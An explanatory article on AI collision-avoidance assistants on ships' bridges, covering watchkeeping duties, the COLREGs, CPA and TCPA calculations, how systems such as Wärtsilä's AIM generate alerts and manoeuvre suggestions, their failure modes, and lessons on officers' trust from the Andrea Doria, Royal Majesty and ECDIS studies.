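# AI collision-avoidance assistants in ships' bridge routines, and how officers' trust in them develops with use

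## What happens on a bridge watch, and where does an AI assistant enter?

An AI collision-avoidance assistant is software on a ship's bridge that detects other vessels, ranks the risk of colliding with each and, in some products, suggests a change of course or speed. The officer of the watch, the qualified officer who has charge of the ship's navigation for a set period and acts for the master, still makes the decision. Officers already follow a routine and a body of law, and use a good deal of equipment. How far they come to trust the assistant, and whether they keep judging the traffic for themselves, depends partly on how the assistant fits in with these.

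### The watch

The bridge watch routine is based on the STCW Code, the international standard for seafarers' training and watchkeeping. The Australian Maritime Safety Authority reproduces the relevant chapter in its information document *Watchkeeping Standards* (2013). The officer of the watch is primarily responsible at all times for safe navigation and for obeying the COLREGs, the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972. Even with the master on the bridge, the officer remains responsible until the master specifically takes over and both of them understand this.

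The officer usually shares the bridge with a lookout, who watches and listens and must have no other duty that interferes with this. A helmsman joins them when the ship needs hand steering, but does not count as the lookout except on small ships with a clear all-round view. In daylight the officer may be the sole lookout if this is safe beyond doubt, the officer has weighed the weather, visibility, traffic and nearby dangers, and help can reach the bridge at once. The officer then watches, navigates and assesses traffic alone. An extra detector is probably most useful on such a watch, but nobody else is there to notice if the officer stops looking out of the window.

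Each watch starts with a handover. The relieving officer waits until their eyes have adapted to the dark, then checks the ship's position, course, speed and draught, the tide and weather, the compass errors, the condition of the navigational equipment and the ships in sight or known to be near. They also check the master's standing orders, which are written instructions to the watch officers. If the ship is in the middle of an avoiding manoeuvre, the officers delay the handover until it is over.

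After that the officer checks course, position and speed at "sufficiently frequent intervals". Near the coast this means fixing the position often, by more than one method where possible, and checking the electronic chart's position by independent means. At least once a watch the officer determines the compass error and tests the autopilot by hand. The Code also calls for radar practice whenever possible in clear weather, when officers can see the traffic without radar.

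The officer starts assessing traffic by taking "frequent and accurate compass bearings of approaching ships". If there is a risk of collision, the officer acts early, then checks that the action is working. The officer calls the master immediately if visibility closes in, other ships' movements cause concern, essential equipment fails, or there is any doubt, but must not wait for the master when the ship needs action at once. The officer also keeps a written record of the ship's movements and navigational activities throughout the watch.

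This chapter of the Code does not mention AI assistants. Its closest provision is a general duty to know how all the navigational equipment on board works and to take account of its operating limitations. Any more specific rules have to come from the company's written procedures.

### The rules for an encounter

In the current edition of the COLREGs, *COLREG* (2026), Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means". Rule 7 requires officers to use all available means to determine whether a risk of collision exists, to treat the risk as real if they have any doubt, and not to make assumptions on scanty information. The basic test needs only a compass. If the bearing of an approaching ship (its direction from one's own) does not appreciably change, there is a risk of collision. A risk can remain even when the bearing changes, particularly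 if the other vessel is very large, is towing something or is already close.

Rule 8 covers action to avoid a collision. If circumstances allow, the action must be positive and taken in ample time, and any change of course or speed must be large enough for the other ship to notice by eye or on radar. The ships must pass at a safe distance, and the officer must keep checking that the action is working until the other ship is past and clear. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *The Merchant Shipping (Distress Signals and Prevention of Collisions) Regulations 1996*, a British notice of 2004, contains the text of this rule and the later ones.

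Rules 13 to 17 settle who moves when two ships can see each other by eye:

- **Overtaking (Rule 13).** The overtaking ship keeps clear. A ship is overtaking if it comes up from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam, the line straight out from the ship's side.
- **Head-on (Rule 14).** Two power-driven ships each turn to starboard.
- **Crossing (Rule 15).** Of two power-driven ships, the one that has the other on its own starboard side gives way, and avoids crossing ahead if it can.
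- **The give-way ship (Rule 16)** takes early and substantial action.
- **The stand-on ship (Rule 17)** keeps its course and speed. It may act alone as soon as it becomes apparent that the other is not taking appropriate action, and it must act once the other ship can no longer prevent the collision by itself.

In fog, when only radar shows the other ship, Rule 19 applies instead and neither ship stands on. Each must take avoiding action in ample time if a close encounter is developing.

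The 22.5 degrees is the only measurement in Rules 5, 7, 8 and 13 to 17. The rules give no figures for "early", a "safe distance" or an "appreciable" change of bearing, so the officer decides what these terms mean for the ship, the water and the traffic. Anyone who programs an assistant has to choose numerical values for them. The list of amendments in the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Navigation Safety* (2016) shows no change to Rules 5 to 17 taking effect after November 2003.

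Mariners call the skill that fills these gaps good seamanship, and Rule 8 requires "due regard" to it, but they find it hard to define. *Navigators' views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation* (Aylward, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 19 Swedish navigators, including final-year students, after simulator runs with an assistant. The participants defined seamanship differently, but they shared the idea of having a good overview, including a sense of how one's own actions affect nearby vessels.

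In the UK Supreme Court judgment *Evergreen Marine (UK) Limited v Nautical Challenge Ltd*, Briggs and Hamblen (2021) treated compliance with the collision rules as the first principle of good seamanship, allowing only limited departures where necessary to avoid immediate danger. The case also shows how hard the rules can be to apply. On a clear night in 2015, the container ship Ever Smart hit the tanker Alexandra 1 outside the port of Jebel Ali, after the two had approached each other on a steady bearing for 23 minutes. The trial judge and the Court of Appeal held that the crossing rules did not govern the encounter, partly because the tanker, moving at about two knots while she waited for a pilot, was not on a defined course. Six years after the collision, the Supreme Court held that ships approaching on a steady bearing can be "crossing" without being on a steady course.

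### CPA and TCPA

Officers and their instruments describe an encounter with two numbers. The closest point of approach (CPA) is the smallest distance the two ships will reach if both hold course and speed, and TCPA is the time until then. Let **r** be the other ship's position relative to one's own and **v** its velocity relative to one's own. Then

TCPA = −(**r**·**v**) / (**v**·**v**)

and CPA is the length of **r** + **v**·TCPA. The formula comes from writing the squared distance between the ships as a function of time and finding its minimum. A negative TCPA means that the closest point has already passed. If **v** is zero the ships are moving in step, and their distance never changes.

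Suppose the officer's ship steers north at 12 knots, and another ship, 5 nautical miles to the east and 7 to the north, steers west at 10 knots. Then **r** = (5, 7) and **v** = (−10, −12), which gives **r**·**v** = −134 and **v**·**v** = 244. TCPA is 0.55 hours, or 33 minutes, and CPA is 0.64 miles, with the other ship crossing ahead. During the first 15 minutes, the range falls from 8.6 miles to 4.7, while the bearing changes by only 3.5 degrees. If the CPA were zero, the bearing would stay constant, so the compass test and the formula detect the same danger.

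The other ship is on the starboard side, so one's own ship gives way. A turn of 30 degrees to starboard at the start would raise the CPA to 3.1 miles and take one's own ship behind the other.

If the other ship slows to 8 knots while one's own ship holds course and speed, the CPA drops to 0.28 miles and the other ship passes astern instead of ahead. The other ship may be entitled to slow down even though she is the stand-on ship. Briggs and Hamblen cite older cases in which a ship that slowed or stopped to pick up a pilot still counted as "keeping" her speed, provided that her purpose was reasonably apparent. The assistant in the Swedish trial, Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM) from the equipment maker Wärtsilä, assumes that other ships hold course and speed, as the formula does. The experts who prepared that trial set its CPA limit at 0.5 miles. The CPA in this encounter is just outside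 that limit if the other ship keeps her original speed, but well inside it if she slows to 8 knots.

### What the machines do already, and what an assistant adds

Three older systems supply most of the data. The automatic radar plotting aid (ARPA) tracks radar echoes, computes their CPA and TCPA, and lets the officer try out a manoeuvre on the screen. Ships use the automatic identification system (AIS) to broadcast their identity, position, course and speed to one another. The electronic chart display and information system (ECDIS) shows the ship on a chart and warns of shallow water ahead.

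These systems can all fail unnoticed. On the night of the Jebel Ali collision, Alexandra 1's AIS was not working, and Ever Smart's ARPA was tracking the pilot launch instead of the tanker until the impact. Both ships could still have taken bearings of each other by compass or radar. Briggs and Hamblen concluded that such systems cannot fully replace watching the other ship and repeatedly taking its bearing.

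Aylward and colleagues place an assistant among these aids using a model that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. The model divides a task into four functions, each of which designers can automate to a different degree.

| Function | Officer unaided | Older aid | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Looks, listens, takes bearings | Radar and AIS show other vessels | Detects vessels or combines data about them |
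| Analysing it | Judges whether a risk exists | ARPA computes CPA and TCPA | Ranks the risks or predicts how traffic will develop |
| Selecting a decision | Applies the rules and chooses a manoeuvre | ARPA tests a manoeuvre that the officer proposes | May propose the manoeuvre itself |
| Carrying it out | Steers, or orders the helm and engines | Autopilot steers the course that the officer sets | None: the officer acts |

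Assistants belong in the first three rows. Some stop at detection or ranking, while AIM covers only part of the third row because the officer may choose a different action. The third row is also where assistants differ most from ARPA, whose trial manoeuvre calculates the outcome of a manoeuvre the officer has thought of, whereas an assistant may suggest one. For the first two rows, Aylward and colleagues point out that gathering information by hand keeps the officer active and "in the loop", so automating it could weaken the officer's grasp of the situation even while it puts more data on the screen.

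### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the officer's expectation that the assistant will help in an uncertain situation. For example, an officer trusts the assistant if they expect it to detect an unlit boat on a dark night, even if no such boat appears.

Reliance is whether the officer follows, checks or ignores the assistant's output. An officer who reads a warning about a crossing ferry and then takes two compass bearings before altering course is checking it. Reliance often goes with trust, but a doubtful officer may follow a suggestion because there is no time to do anything else, and a trusting one may take the bearings because the master's standing orders require them. An officer's conduct can therefore reveal little about their trust. In the Ever Smart case, for example, the trial judge found that the bridge team kept a defective lookout by eye and by radar, but this finding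 doesn't establish what the master believed about his ARPA.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the assistant is in the current situation. For example, an assistant might rarely miss a merchant ship broadcasting on AIS but often miss small wooden boats in heavy rain. An officer with calibrated trust would vary that trust during the voyage, relying on the assistant in the open shipping lane but posting an extra lookout when the rain reaches the fishing grounds.

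Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. For example, after some weeks without a missed target, an officer stops scanning the sea by eye near fishing grounds, and a boat that the assistant has not detected comes close before anyone sees it. Checking less is not complacent in itself, since a very reliable tool needs less checking. An observer who calls an officer complacent has to know how reliable the tool was in those conditions and how much checking that justified, and both are hard to establish on a working ship.

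Automation bias occurs when an officer decides to follow a recommendation without weighing other available evidence. For example, the assistant may suggest a turn to starboard for a crossing tanker, and the officer turns even though the lookout has just reported a yacht close on the starboard bow. Unlike the complacent officer, who did not look for the fishing boat, this officer had the report of the yacht but gave it no weight.

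## How does an assistant arrive at an alert or a suggested manoeuvre?

Cameras, radar and AIS pick up other vessels. The assistant's software classifies what they pick up, combines the measurements into one track for each vessel and ranks the tracks by risk of collision. If a track's risk crosses a set limit, the assistant alerts the officer. An advisory assistant also computes a change of course or speed.

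*Navigating the future*, a product page from the equipment maker ABB, lists lookout assistance and collision avoidance as separate modules. An assistant that only detects and warns can miss a boat or report one that isn't there. An advisory assistant can make the same errors, and it can also suggest a bad turn even when it has detected the other ship correctly.

### From sensors to tracks

No single sensor works in all conditions. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility*, compared the main ones:

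| Sensor | What it supplies | What degrades it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera | A detailed picture at medium range, good for identifying a vessel | Darkness, haze, rain, snow, glare |
| Thermal camera | A heat image, by night as well as by day | Heavy rain, warm backgrounds |
| X-band radar | Range and bearing at long range, with finer detail for small targets | Waves, rain, snow, other radars |
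| S-band radar | Range and bearing at long range, with coarser detail but better performance in bad weather | Waves, rain, other radars |
| AIS | Identity, position, course and speed at long range | Ships that switch it off, false signals, radio interference |

A camera picture gives an object's direction, but the software has to estimate the distance. Typically, a neural network trained on labelled pictures searches each frame for objects. It assigns each object a class, such as cargo ship, sailing boat or buoy, and a score for how well the object fits that class. The designer chooses the score above which an object counts as detected. The class matters because the COLREGs give a vessel engaged in fishing, for example, different rights from a container ship.

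On radar, the software looks for an echo that keeps returning from sweep to sweep. The governing standard is *Adoption of the revised performance standards for radar equipment*, a 2004 resolution of the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping. It requires a target to show in at least 8 out of 10 sweeps in clear conditions. Two small targets side by side must appear as separate echoes only if they are at least 2.5 degrees apart. At 1.5 miles this is about 120 metres, so two fishing boats closer together than that may look like one.

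The assistant then has to work out which measurements belong to the same vessel. *NavEYE* (2026), a research system for combining cameras, radar and AIS, first pairs AIS reports with radar tracks and then matches the pairs to objects in the camera picture. It does the first step by gating, which means accepting a pair only if the AIS and radar data agree within set limits. Suppose AIS reports a ship 6 miles away on a bearing of 050°, moving west at 15 knots, and radar shows an echo at 6.1 miles with the same bearing, course and speed. These are almost certainly the same ship. If the limits are too tight, one ship appears twice on the screen. If they are too loose, the software may assign a fishing boat's echo to the merchant ship beside it, and the boat disappears from the list of vessels.

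### From a track to an alert

Once the assistant has a track, it can compute CPA and TCPA and compare them with the limits the officer or company has set. AIM, the Wärtsilä assistant from the Swedish simulator trial, marks a ship in red when both values fall within the limits.

Suppose one's own ship steers north at 15 knots, and another ship, 6 nautical miles away on a bearing of 050°, steers west at 15 knots. Then **r** = (4.60, 3.86) and **v** = (−15, −15). TCPA is 16.9 minutes, CPA is 0.52 miles, and one's own ship crosses about 0.74 miles ahead of the other's bow.

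The other ship is on the starboard side, so one's own ship must give way and, if possible, avoid crossing ahead. This duty applies only if there is a risk of collision, but under Rule 7 doubt counts as risk, and an officer could easily be in doubt when two ships closing at 21 knots will pass about half a mile apart. An assistant with a CPA limit of 0.5 miles nevertheless gives no alert. If the other ship's bearing were 049° instead, the CPA would be 0.42 miles and the alert would sound, although the officer's duty would be the same.

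The instruments are not accurate enough to distinguish these two cases reliably. The IMO standard allows an error of one degree in a radar bearing. A constant error would rotate the other ship's relative track and leave the CPA unchanged, but errors that vary from sweep to sweep distort the track. ARPA smooths out these varying errors over time, though not completely. Weber, Sanchez-Heres and Sjöblom (2023), in *COLREG 2*, note that the standard requires a tracked CPA to be accurate to within 0.3 miles with 95% probability, and that the error can grow when either ship manoeuvres. With an error of up to 0.3 miles, the true CPA could be anywhere from 0.22 to 0.82 miles when the display shows 0.52 miles.

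A limit of one mile would flag this encounter, but in busy waters it would also flag many ships that pass each other safely. The experts who chose the 0.5-mile limit for the Swedish trial drew on a study of 600,000 encounters, in which ships in the narrow strait between Helsingør and Helsingborg kept only about 0.3 miles clear around themselves. No single limit suits both that strait and the open sea. A CPA limit alone also does not check whether one's own ship has to give way and is about to cross ahead of the other, so a designer could add a separate test for that.

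*COLREG 2* includes a simulated encounter much like this one. Weber, Sanchez-Heres and Sjöblom ran a later version of AIM without officers, letting the software accept its own suggestions, which Wärtsilä does not intend it to do. The runs therefore show what the algorithm proposes, not how a crewed ship would behave. Instead of a CPA circle, this version used a safety domain, an off-centre oval around the ship that others should stay out of. The give-way ship was due to cross half a mile ahead of the other. At first AIM did not class the other ship as dangerous, then it switched repeatedly between dangerous and safe. It eventually turned the give-way ship to starboard. The turn put that ship inside the other's larger domain, so the other ship turned to starboard too. The give-way ship then swung back to port.

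### From an alert to a suggested manoeuvre

Wärtsilä's *The evolving intelligence behind smart navigation* presents AIM's collision avoidance as an extension of the radar's trial manoeuvre. With more computing power, the software can try every possible manoeuvre and pick the best. When Wärtsilä wrote this, only ports were using AIM, as part of their traffic management systems.

*Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation* (Weber, Aylward and colleagues, 2022), a longer report on the Swedish trial, gives the fullest description of AIM. It covers only the system's inputs, settings and output, because Wärtsilä did not disclose the algorithm. AIM combines data from the compass, speed log, GPS, AIS and ARPA with the electronic chart, the planned route and a model of how the ship turns and stops.

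The officer sets three values:

- **The CPA limit** is the distance that AIM tries to keep from other ships. A larger limit usually produces a bigger change of course or speed.
- **The TCPA limit** determines how early a suggestion appears. A longer limit brings an earlier suggestion with a smaller turn.
- **The action time** is the minimum delay before the suggested manoeuvre begins, which gives the officer time to consider it.

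In the trial these were 0.5 miles, 24 minutes and 2 minutes. The researchers chose 24 minutes partly for convenience, since each exercise lasted 20 to 25 minutes and they wanted a suggestion on the screen from the start. A later study they cite, of 13 days of AIS data from Norwegian waters, found that ships acted on average 18 to 20 minutes before the closest point and passed about 0.6 miles apart. These averages are close to the trial settings, but individual ships varied widely.

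If AIM cannot find a manoeuvre that respects the CPA limit, it automatically lowers the limit and notifies the officer. An officer who misses this notice may believe that the suggested manoeuvre keeps half a mile clear when it does not. The later version could shrink its safety domain in the same way. In one of the 2023 runs, it steered a ship to starboard to avoid an oncoming vessel, as Rule 14 requires, and then between a stationary fishing boat and a shoal, about 260 metres from the shallow water. Weber and colleagues point out that the charted position of a shoal can be wrong by more than 500 metres.

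AIM highlights one primary suggestion and draws a dashed line to the ship that mainly prompted it. The officer can also open alternatives, such as slowing down instead of turning. The "play ahead" display moves all the ships forward in time, with the officer's ship following the suggestion and the others holding course and speed, so the officer can see where they would all end up before deciding. When the officer accepts a suggestion, it becomes part of the ship's route. If the autopilot is following the route, it makes the turn without a further command, but a change of speed is normally still manual.

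The encounter above shows why an adviser needs more than a distance limit. The table gives the CPA if one's own ship turns to starboard at the start and both ships then hold course and speed. The figures do not include the time a real ship needs to turn.

| Turn to starboard | CPA in miles | Who crosses ahead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | Own ship |
| 10° | 0 | Collision course |
| 20° | 0.52 | The other ship |
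| 30° | 1.04 | The other ship |
| 60° | 2.54 | The other ship |

A cautious turn of 10 degrees is the worst choice here. A turn of 20 degrees barely satisfies the half-mile limit and still leaves the bow pointing ahead of the other ship. If the bearing is 049°, the smallest whole-degree turn that clears the limit is 2 degrees to port. Officers on the other ship would hardly notice such a turn, and the turning ship would still cross ahead of theirs. A program that minimised only the deviation from the route would select this turn, so the programmer has to build in the duties to act visibly and to avoid crossing ahead.

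Weber and colleagues found that AIM's turns in crossing encounters were often too small to be obvious to the other ship. They recommend that the give-way ship turn until her bow points astern of the other, then come back gradually as the other ship passes. In the worked encounter this means turning more than 50 degrees.

In the Swedish trial, navigators wrote down their own plans, which Weber and colleagues compared with AIM's first suggestion. Of the 55 plans, 17 were practically the same as that suggestion, 23 used the same type of manoeuvre but might begin later and so need a larger change, and 15 did not match. The combined agreement of 73% therefore includes many cases in which the navigator and the software differed on when to act. AIM suggested that some ships hold course and speed for at least 15 minutes and then turn. Some navigators on stand-on ships found it odd to get a suggestion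 at all, but the later turn was only for use if the give-way ships did nothing.

New Atlas' *AI co-pilot uses machine learning to reduce deadly sea collisions* describes SMART-SEA, a research system from Texas A&M University that uses raw radar data instead of AIS. It applies a version of the velocity obstacle method, which rules out every combination of course and speed that would lead to a collision if the other ship held its course and speed. The researchers added decision rules drawn from focus groups with seafarers. The German maker Anschütz sells a collision avoidance system that Ferry Shipping News' *Smart collision avoidance for ferries and passenger vessels* calls a "virtual backup officer". The article reads like the maker's publicity and gives no evidence of how well the system performs.

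### Measuring detection

Two measures of how well a detector works are recall, the share of real objects it finds, and precision, the share of its detections that are real. Suppose there are 100 objects around a ship during a voyage, and the detector finds 95 of them but also reports 19 that do not exist. Its recall is 95/100, or 95%. Its precision is 95/(95 + 19), or 83%, so one detection in six is false.

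Designers can usually raise precision or recall by letting the other fall. If the software requires a higher score before it reports an object, it makes fewer false detections but misses more real boats. Precision also depends on the traffic. If the same system makes 19 false detections on a quiet passage with only 10 real objects, its precision is at most 34%, even though the detector has not changed. An officer cannot tell from either number which objects the system misses, because five missed buoys in daylight lower recall as much as five missed fishing boats at night.

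Lloyd's Register, a classification society that sets technical standards for ships and inspects them, used both measures in an evaluation of Orca AI's camera system that it published in 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *Lloyds Register evaluates AI-based nautical navigation*, the system was on a feeder container ship, which carries containers between large hubs and smaller ports. The ship sailed 828 nautical miles from Gioia Tauro in Italy to Marsaxlokk in Malta by way of Bar in Montenegro, passing through the Strait of Messina, congested port approaches, an anchorage and open water. The SeaPod device has daylight and thermal cameras mounted above the bridge, and software identifies objects and estimates their distance.

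An assessor from Lloyd's Register travelled on board and gave feedback on performance and usability, and the team also collected feedback from the crew. The evaluation compared SeaPod with established navigation references. Computer Weekly names precision and recall as the measures but reports no value for either, so its account does not show how accurate SeaPod was. A single voyage would cover only a small range of weather and traffic. The choice of reference also limits which misses an evaluator can count, since a wooden boat would be left out if it appeared on neither radar nor AIS and nobody saw it.

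Orca AI's co-founder Dor Raviv cited the system's use on more than 1,200 vessels as evidence that earlier and more accurate detection leads to better decisions. That figure shows that shipowners are buying the system, but it is weak evidence of accuracy and no evidence that officers on those ships make better decisions than before.

### How the chain fails

If its inputs are wrong, an assistant can give a wrong answer with no visible fault in the software. In the worked encounter, the CPA is only about 40 metres outside the half-mile limit, so a small error in the other ship's reported position can decide whether the alert sounds. AIS positions depend on satellite navigation and correct installation, and Weber and colleagues cite tests in which AIS data lagged behind manoeuvring ships. Spoofing, the deliberate transmission of false signals, can make a ship appear miles from its true position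 or show one that does not exist. An assistant that also uses radar can check for an echo at the ship's AIS position. For technical reasons, AIM had no radar data in either the 2022 or the 2023 simulations, so neither project tested this safeguard.

Accurate data can also mislead if the software uses the wrong kind. The COLREGs depend on where a ship is heading through the water, but AIS also broadcasts her track over the ground, which can differ from her heading when a current pushes her sideways. An assistant that uses the ground track may class a head-on meeting as a crossing and apply the wrong rule.

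Small unlit boats are hard for every sensor to detect. They often carry no AIS, and an ordinary camera can't pick them up in the dark. A thermal camera may detect the crew or engine, though heavy rain weakens the image. The IMO standard's tests assume that a 10-metre boat reflects X-band radar half as strongly as a typical navigation buoy, and the standard allows for further loss of detection in rain and waves. Liu and colleagues still listed small-object detection as an open problem in 2026. Combining sensors helps if at least one of them detects the boat, but if none does, the assistant's screen gives no sign that it is there.

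Successive encounters cause a different problem. When AIM changes the route to avoid a ship, it bases its next calculation on the new route and keeps no record of the encounter that led to the change. In one 2023 simulation, two ships altered course to avoid each other, and their new routes then crossed. AIM on the first ship detected a crossing and began to give way. AIM on the second found no conflict, because that ship's planned route already avoided all traffic, and turned the ship to port at the next waypoint. Both ships kept recalculating as they turned, and Weber and colleagues warn that such calculations can loop without reaching a solution. An officer would remember why the ships had turned and could call the other bridge by radio.

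When another ship turns unexpectedly, the assumption that she will hold course and speed no longer holds. If the other ship in the worked encounter reaches a waypoint after five minutes and alters course by 10 degrees to starboard, the CPA drops from 0.52 miles to 0.15, with about 13 minutes left. The assistant can respond only after the sensors have registered the change, whereas an officer watching by eye in good visibility may see the other ship's outline change sooner. While she is turning, her projected path changes direction, and AIM may briefly treat her as a threat and suggest a manoeuvre that is unnecessary a minute later.

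Navigators are not especially good at predicting such turns either. In the 2022 trial they wrote down what they expected the other ships to do, and Weber and colleagues judged 42 of the 109 predictions wrong. Most navigators still kept to their original plan or only had to adjust it, because a wrong prediction about another ship often made little difference to their own manoeuvre.

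## What happened when radar, plotting aids and electronic charts became routine?

Radar, ARPA and satellite positioning were once as new on the bridge as AI assistants are now. As each became routine, officers kept some of their own checks and dropped others. Accident investigators have recorded some of the results.

### Radar and ARPA

On the night of 25 July 1956, the Swedish liner Stockholm hit the Italian liner Andrea Doria in fog off Nantucket, Massachusetts. The Andrea Doria sank the next morning, and 51 people died on the two ships. Officers on each ship had detected the other by radar several miles away. The Andrea Doria's officers watched the echo without plotting it, judged that the other ship would pass to starboard, and turned slightly to port to give it more room. The Stockholm's third officer did plot the echo, concluded that the ships would pass port to port, and turned to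 starboard. Both ships had therefore turned south, each reducing the room the other was trying to make. The owners settled before any court had decided who had read the radar correctly.

Radars of that time showed only where another ship was. To find the CPA, an officer marked the echo, waited some minutes, marked it again and drew a line through the marks. When two ships meet nearly head-on, small errors in this plot matter a great deal. If an officer plots a ship 2 degrees to port at 10 miles and 4 degrees to port at 6 miles, the line gives a CPA of half a mile. But if the second bearing is wrong and the ship is still 2 degrees to port, her bearing is constant and the ships are on a collision course. On a radar picture aligned with the ship's bow, a 2-degree swing of the bow as the officer reads the bearing is enough to cause this error.

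The Andrea Doria's officers trusted their impression of the radar echo and did not plot it. Rule 7 of the current COLREGs requires plotting or equivalent systematic observation of radar echoes. In response to the collision, engineers began developing automatic radar plotting aids (ARPA), and the first commercial set went to the cargo liner Taimyr in 1969. IMO's stated aim for ARPA was to let an observer handle several targets as well as they could handle one by manual plotting.

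With ARPA, the officer no longer has to plot by hand, but has to make sure that the computer is tracking the right echo. On Ever Smart, the ARPA was following the pilot launch instead of the tanker, and nobody checked this in time.

### The Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995, with 1,509 people on board. The fullest account of the voyage is the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

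The ship's autopilot steered along a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, the antenna cable began to separate from its connection, and within another 20 minutes the receiver had lost the satellite signal for the rest of the voyage. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, compass course and measured speed. This estimate did not correct for wind and current pushing the ship sideways.

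The receiver chirped for one second, then displayed "DR" for dead reckoning and "SOL" to show that it had no satellite position. No officer noticed either message until after the grounding. The receiver could also have triggered a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

As a safeguard, the autopilot calculated a separate dead-reckoning position and sounded an alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. But the GPS receiver was now using the same compass and speed log as the autopilot, so the two positions agreed however far the ship drifted. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but STN Atlas had not programmed its autopilot to read that mark.

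Wind and sea from the east-northeast pushed the ship off her track. She was 17 miles off it when she grounded about 33 hours later, so she had drifted sideways at an average of only half a knot.

The watches seemed normal for more than a day. The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master required, but they took the coordinates from the GPS, so the chart always agreed with the autopilot's map. A second receiver, Loran-C, which used radio signals from shore stations, gave the correct position at the grounding site, but the second officer regarded it as a spare. The chief officer testified that he compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to believe, because the ship was probably more than 10 miles off track by then, and the NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking.

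Other evidence on the bridge came from a logger against the back wall, which took its data from the GPS. It recorded courses alternating between 197° and 000° while the ship was steering about 336°.

Most of the cues that the officers could have noticed without comparing instruments came on the second evening:

| Time | Cue | What the officer made of it |
|---|---|---|
| 18:45 | A radar echo appears where the chief officer expects the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes | He takes it for that buoy, though glare stops him from confirming it by eye. It is probably another buoy, 15 miles away from the right one |
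| About 20:30 | Lookouts report a yellow light, then several high red lights | The second officer, now on watch, acknowledges the reports but does nothing. The red lights are on Nantucket, and ships in the traffic lanes can't normally see them |
| 20:42 | A fishing boat calls a "cruise boat" by radio | If he hears the call, he has little reason to think it is for him, because the position given is about 17 miles from where he believes he is |
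| About 21:20 | The next buoy fails to appear | He supposes that the radar missed it, and later tells the master that he has seen it |
| About 22:15 | A lookout reports blue and white water ahead | He acknowledges the report but does nothing |
| 22:20 | The ship veers sharply | He switches to manual steering |

The master ran to the bridge, set a radar to the 12-mile range and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. The second officer had been using the 6-mile range. At 22:25 the ship ran onto a shoal. No one was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The depth alarm was still on its harbour setting of zero. At its usual setting of 3 metres below the keel, it might have warned the second officer up to 40 minutes earlier.

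The NTSB named the officers' overreliance on automation as part of the probable cause, along with the company's training, the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the cues. It also described a "primary/backup inversion", a term from aviation research. The officers were supposed to rely mainly on the receiver's messages to detect a GPS failure and use the autopilot's alarm as a backup, but they relied on the alarm and stopped looking for the messages.

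### Why the officers kept going

In *On Your Watch*, Lützhöft and Dekker (2002) retell the voyage from the crew's side. They assume that people do what seems reasonable given their knowledge, goals and limited attention, and ask why each decision made sense at the time.

The GPS receiver stood behind a curtain at the chart table, and the letters "DR" and "SOL" were about one-sixth the size of the position figures. Officers went there to read a position, which the receiver still displayed. Lützhöft and Dekker distinguish available data from observable data, whose implications people can see while they work. "DR" and "SOL" were available all the way from Bermuda, but an officer who was not expecting a failure could easily overlook them.

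Earlier GPS trouble had been obvious. When the ship's structure blocked the signal, the map jerked around the radar screen and the autopilot's alarm usually sounded. The crew called this "chopping", and saw much less of it after the company moved the antenna in February 1995. By then they had learned to take a steady map as a correct one, because the map had jerked in every failure they had seen.

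The same reasoning applies to the last evening, when the second officer shortened the radar range because officers normally do so near the coast to see close dangers clearly. The master visited the bridge twice during that watch, looked at the same map and corrected nothing, which probably reassured the second officer.

Lützhöft and Dekker argue more generally that automation changes the task instead of replacing part of it. An officer who fixes the position by hand has to take bearings, compare them and notice when they disagree. With an automatic system, the officer has to notice when the machine is wrong, which requires knowing its modes and where its data comes from. Automation can also delay the consequences of an error, as it did by more than a day on the Royal Majesty. None of the ship's officers had served on a ship with an integrated bridge before. The company had not bought the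 maker's classroom and simulator training, and the second officer had learned the system during three weeks on board, mostly in routine conditions.

Lützhöft and Dekker's argument explains the missed GPS messages well, but it is weaker on the last two hours. They write that the second officer overlooked no warnings because nothing looked like a warning to him. But he knew that he had not seen the buoy, and the ship's procedures required him to call the master if an expected mark did not appear. They suggest that, to him, the buoy stood for a position on the track, which the GPS showed he had passed. Even so, his false report took away the master's only check that did not depend on the GPS. An analyst who looks for the sense in every action can find some in almost any conduct, so the method is more useful for explaining errors than for judging which ones an officer should have avoided.

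Afterwards, STN Atlas updated how its systems read position data and took steps to prevent receivers that can switch to dead reckoning from being connected to them. The NTSB recommended that the cruise line provide regular formal training and make sure that officers used more than one source of position and reported missing marks to the master.

### Electronic charts

The Royal Majesty's officers still plotted on paper. ECDIS plots the ship's position on the chart continuously, so officers no longer need an hourly plot to see where she is. Ships still run aground despite its shallow-water alarms. After the Muros grounded on Haisborough Sand, off the English coast, British investigators found that her officers had "either overlooked, disabled or ignored" the safeguards, the shipping news site gCaptain (2017) reported. The investigators then began studying how officers use ECDIS in practice.

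The UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) and its Danish counterpart (DMAIB) interviewed 155 users and studied 31 ships between February and July 2018 for their joint *Application and usability of ECDIS safety study*, published in 2021. DMAIB's *ECDIS Application and Usability* contains the detailed findings.

Officers most valued having a continuous position. They also liked having radar and AIS on the same screen. Nearly all called ARPA their main tool for avoiding collisions, but some seemed to accept the CPA calculated from AIS without question. One cruise ship officer said, "Probably everyone uses AIS more than they should."

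The alarms were much less popular. Most users disabled them or ignored the alerts, according to DMAIB's summary of the study. Some never set the alarm limits, some muted the sound, and some disconnected the sounder when they could not mute it.

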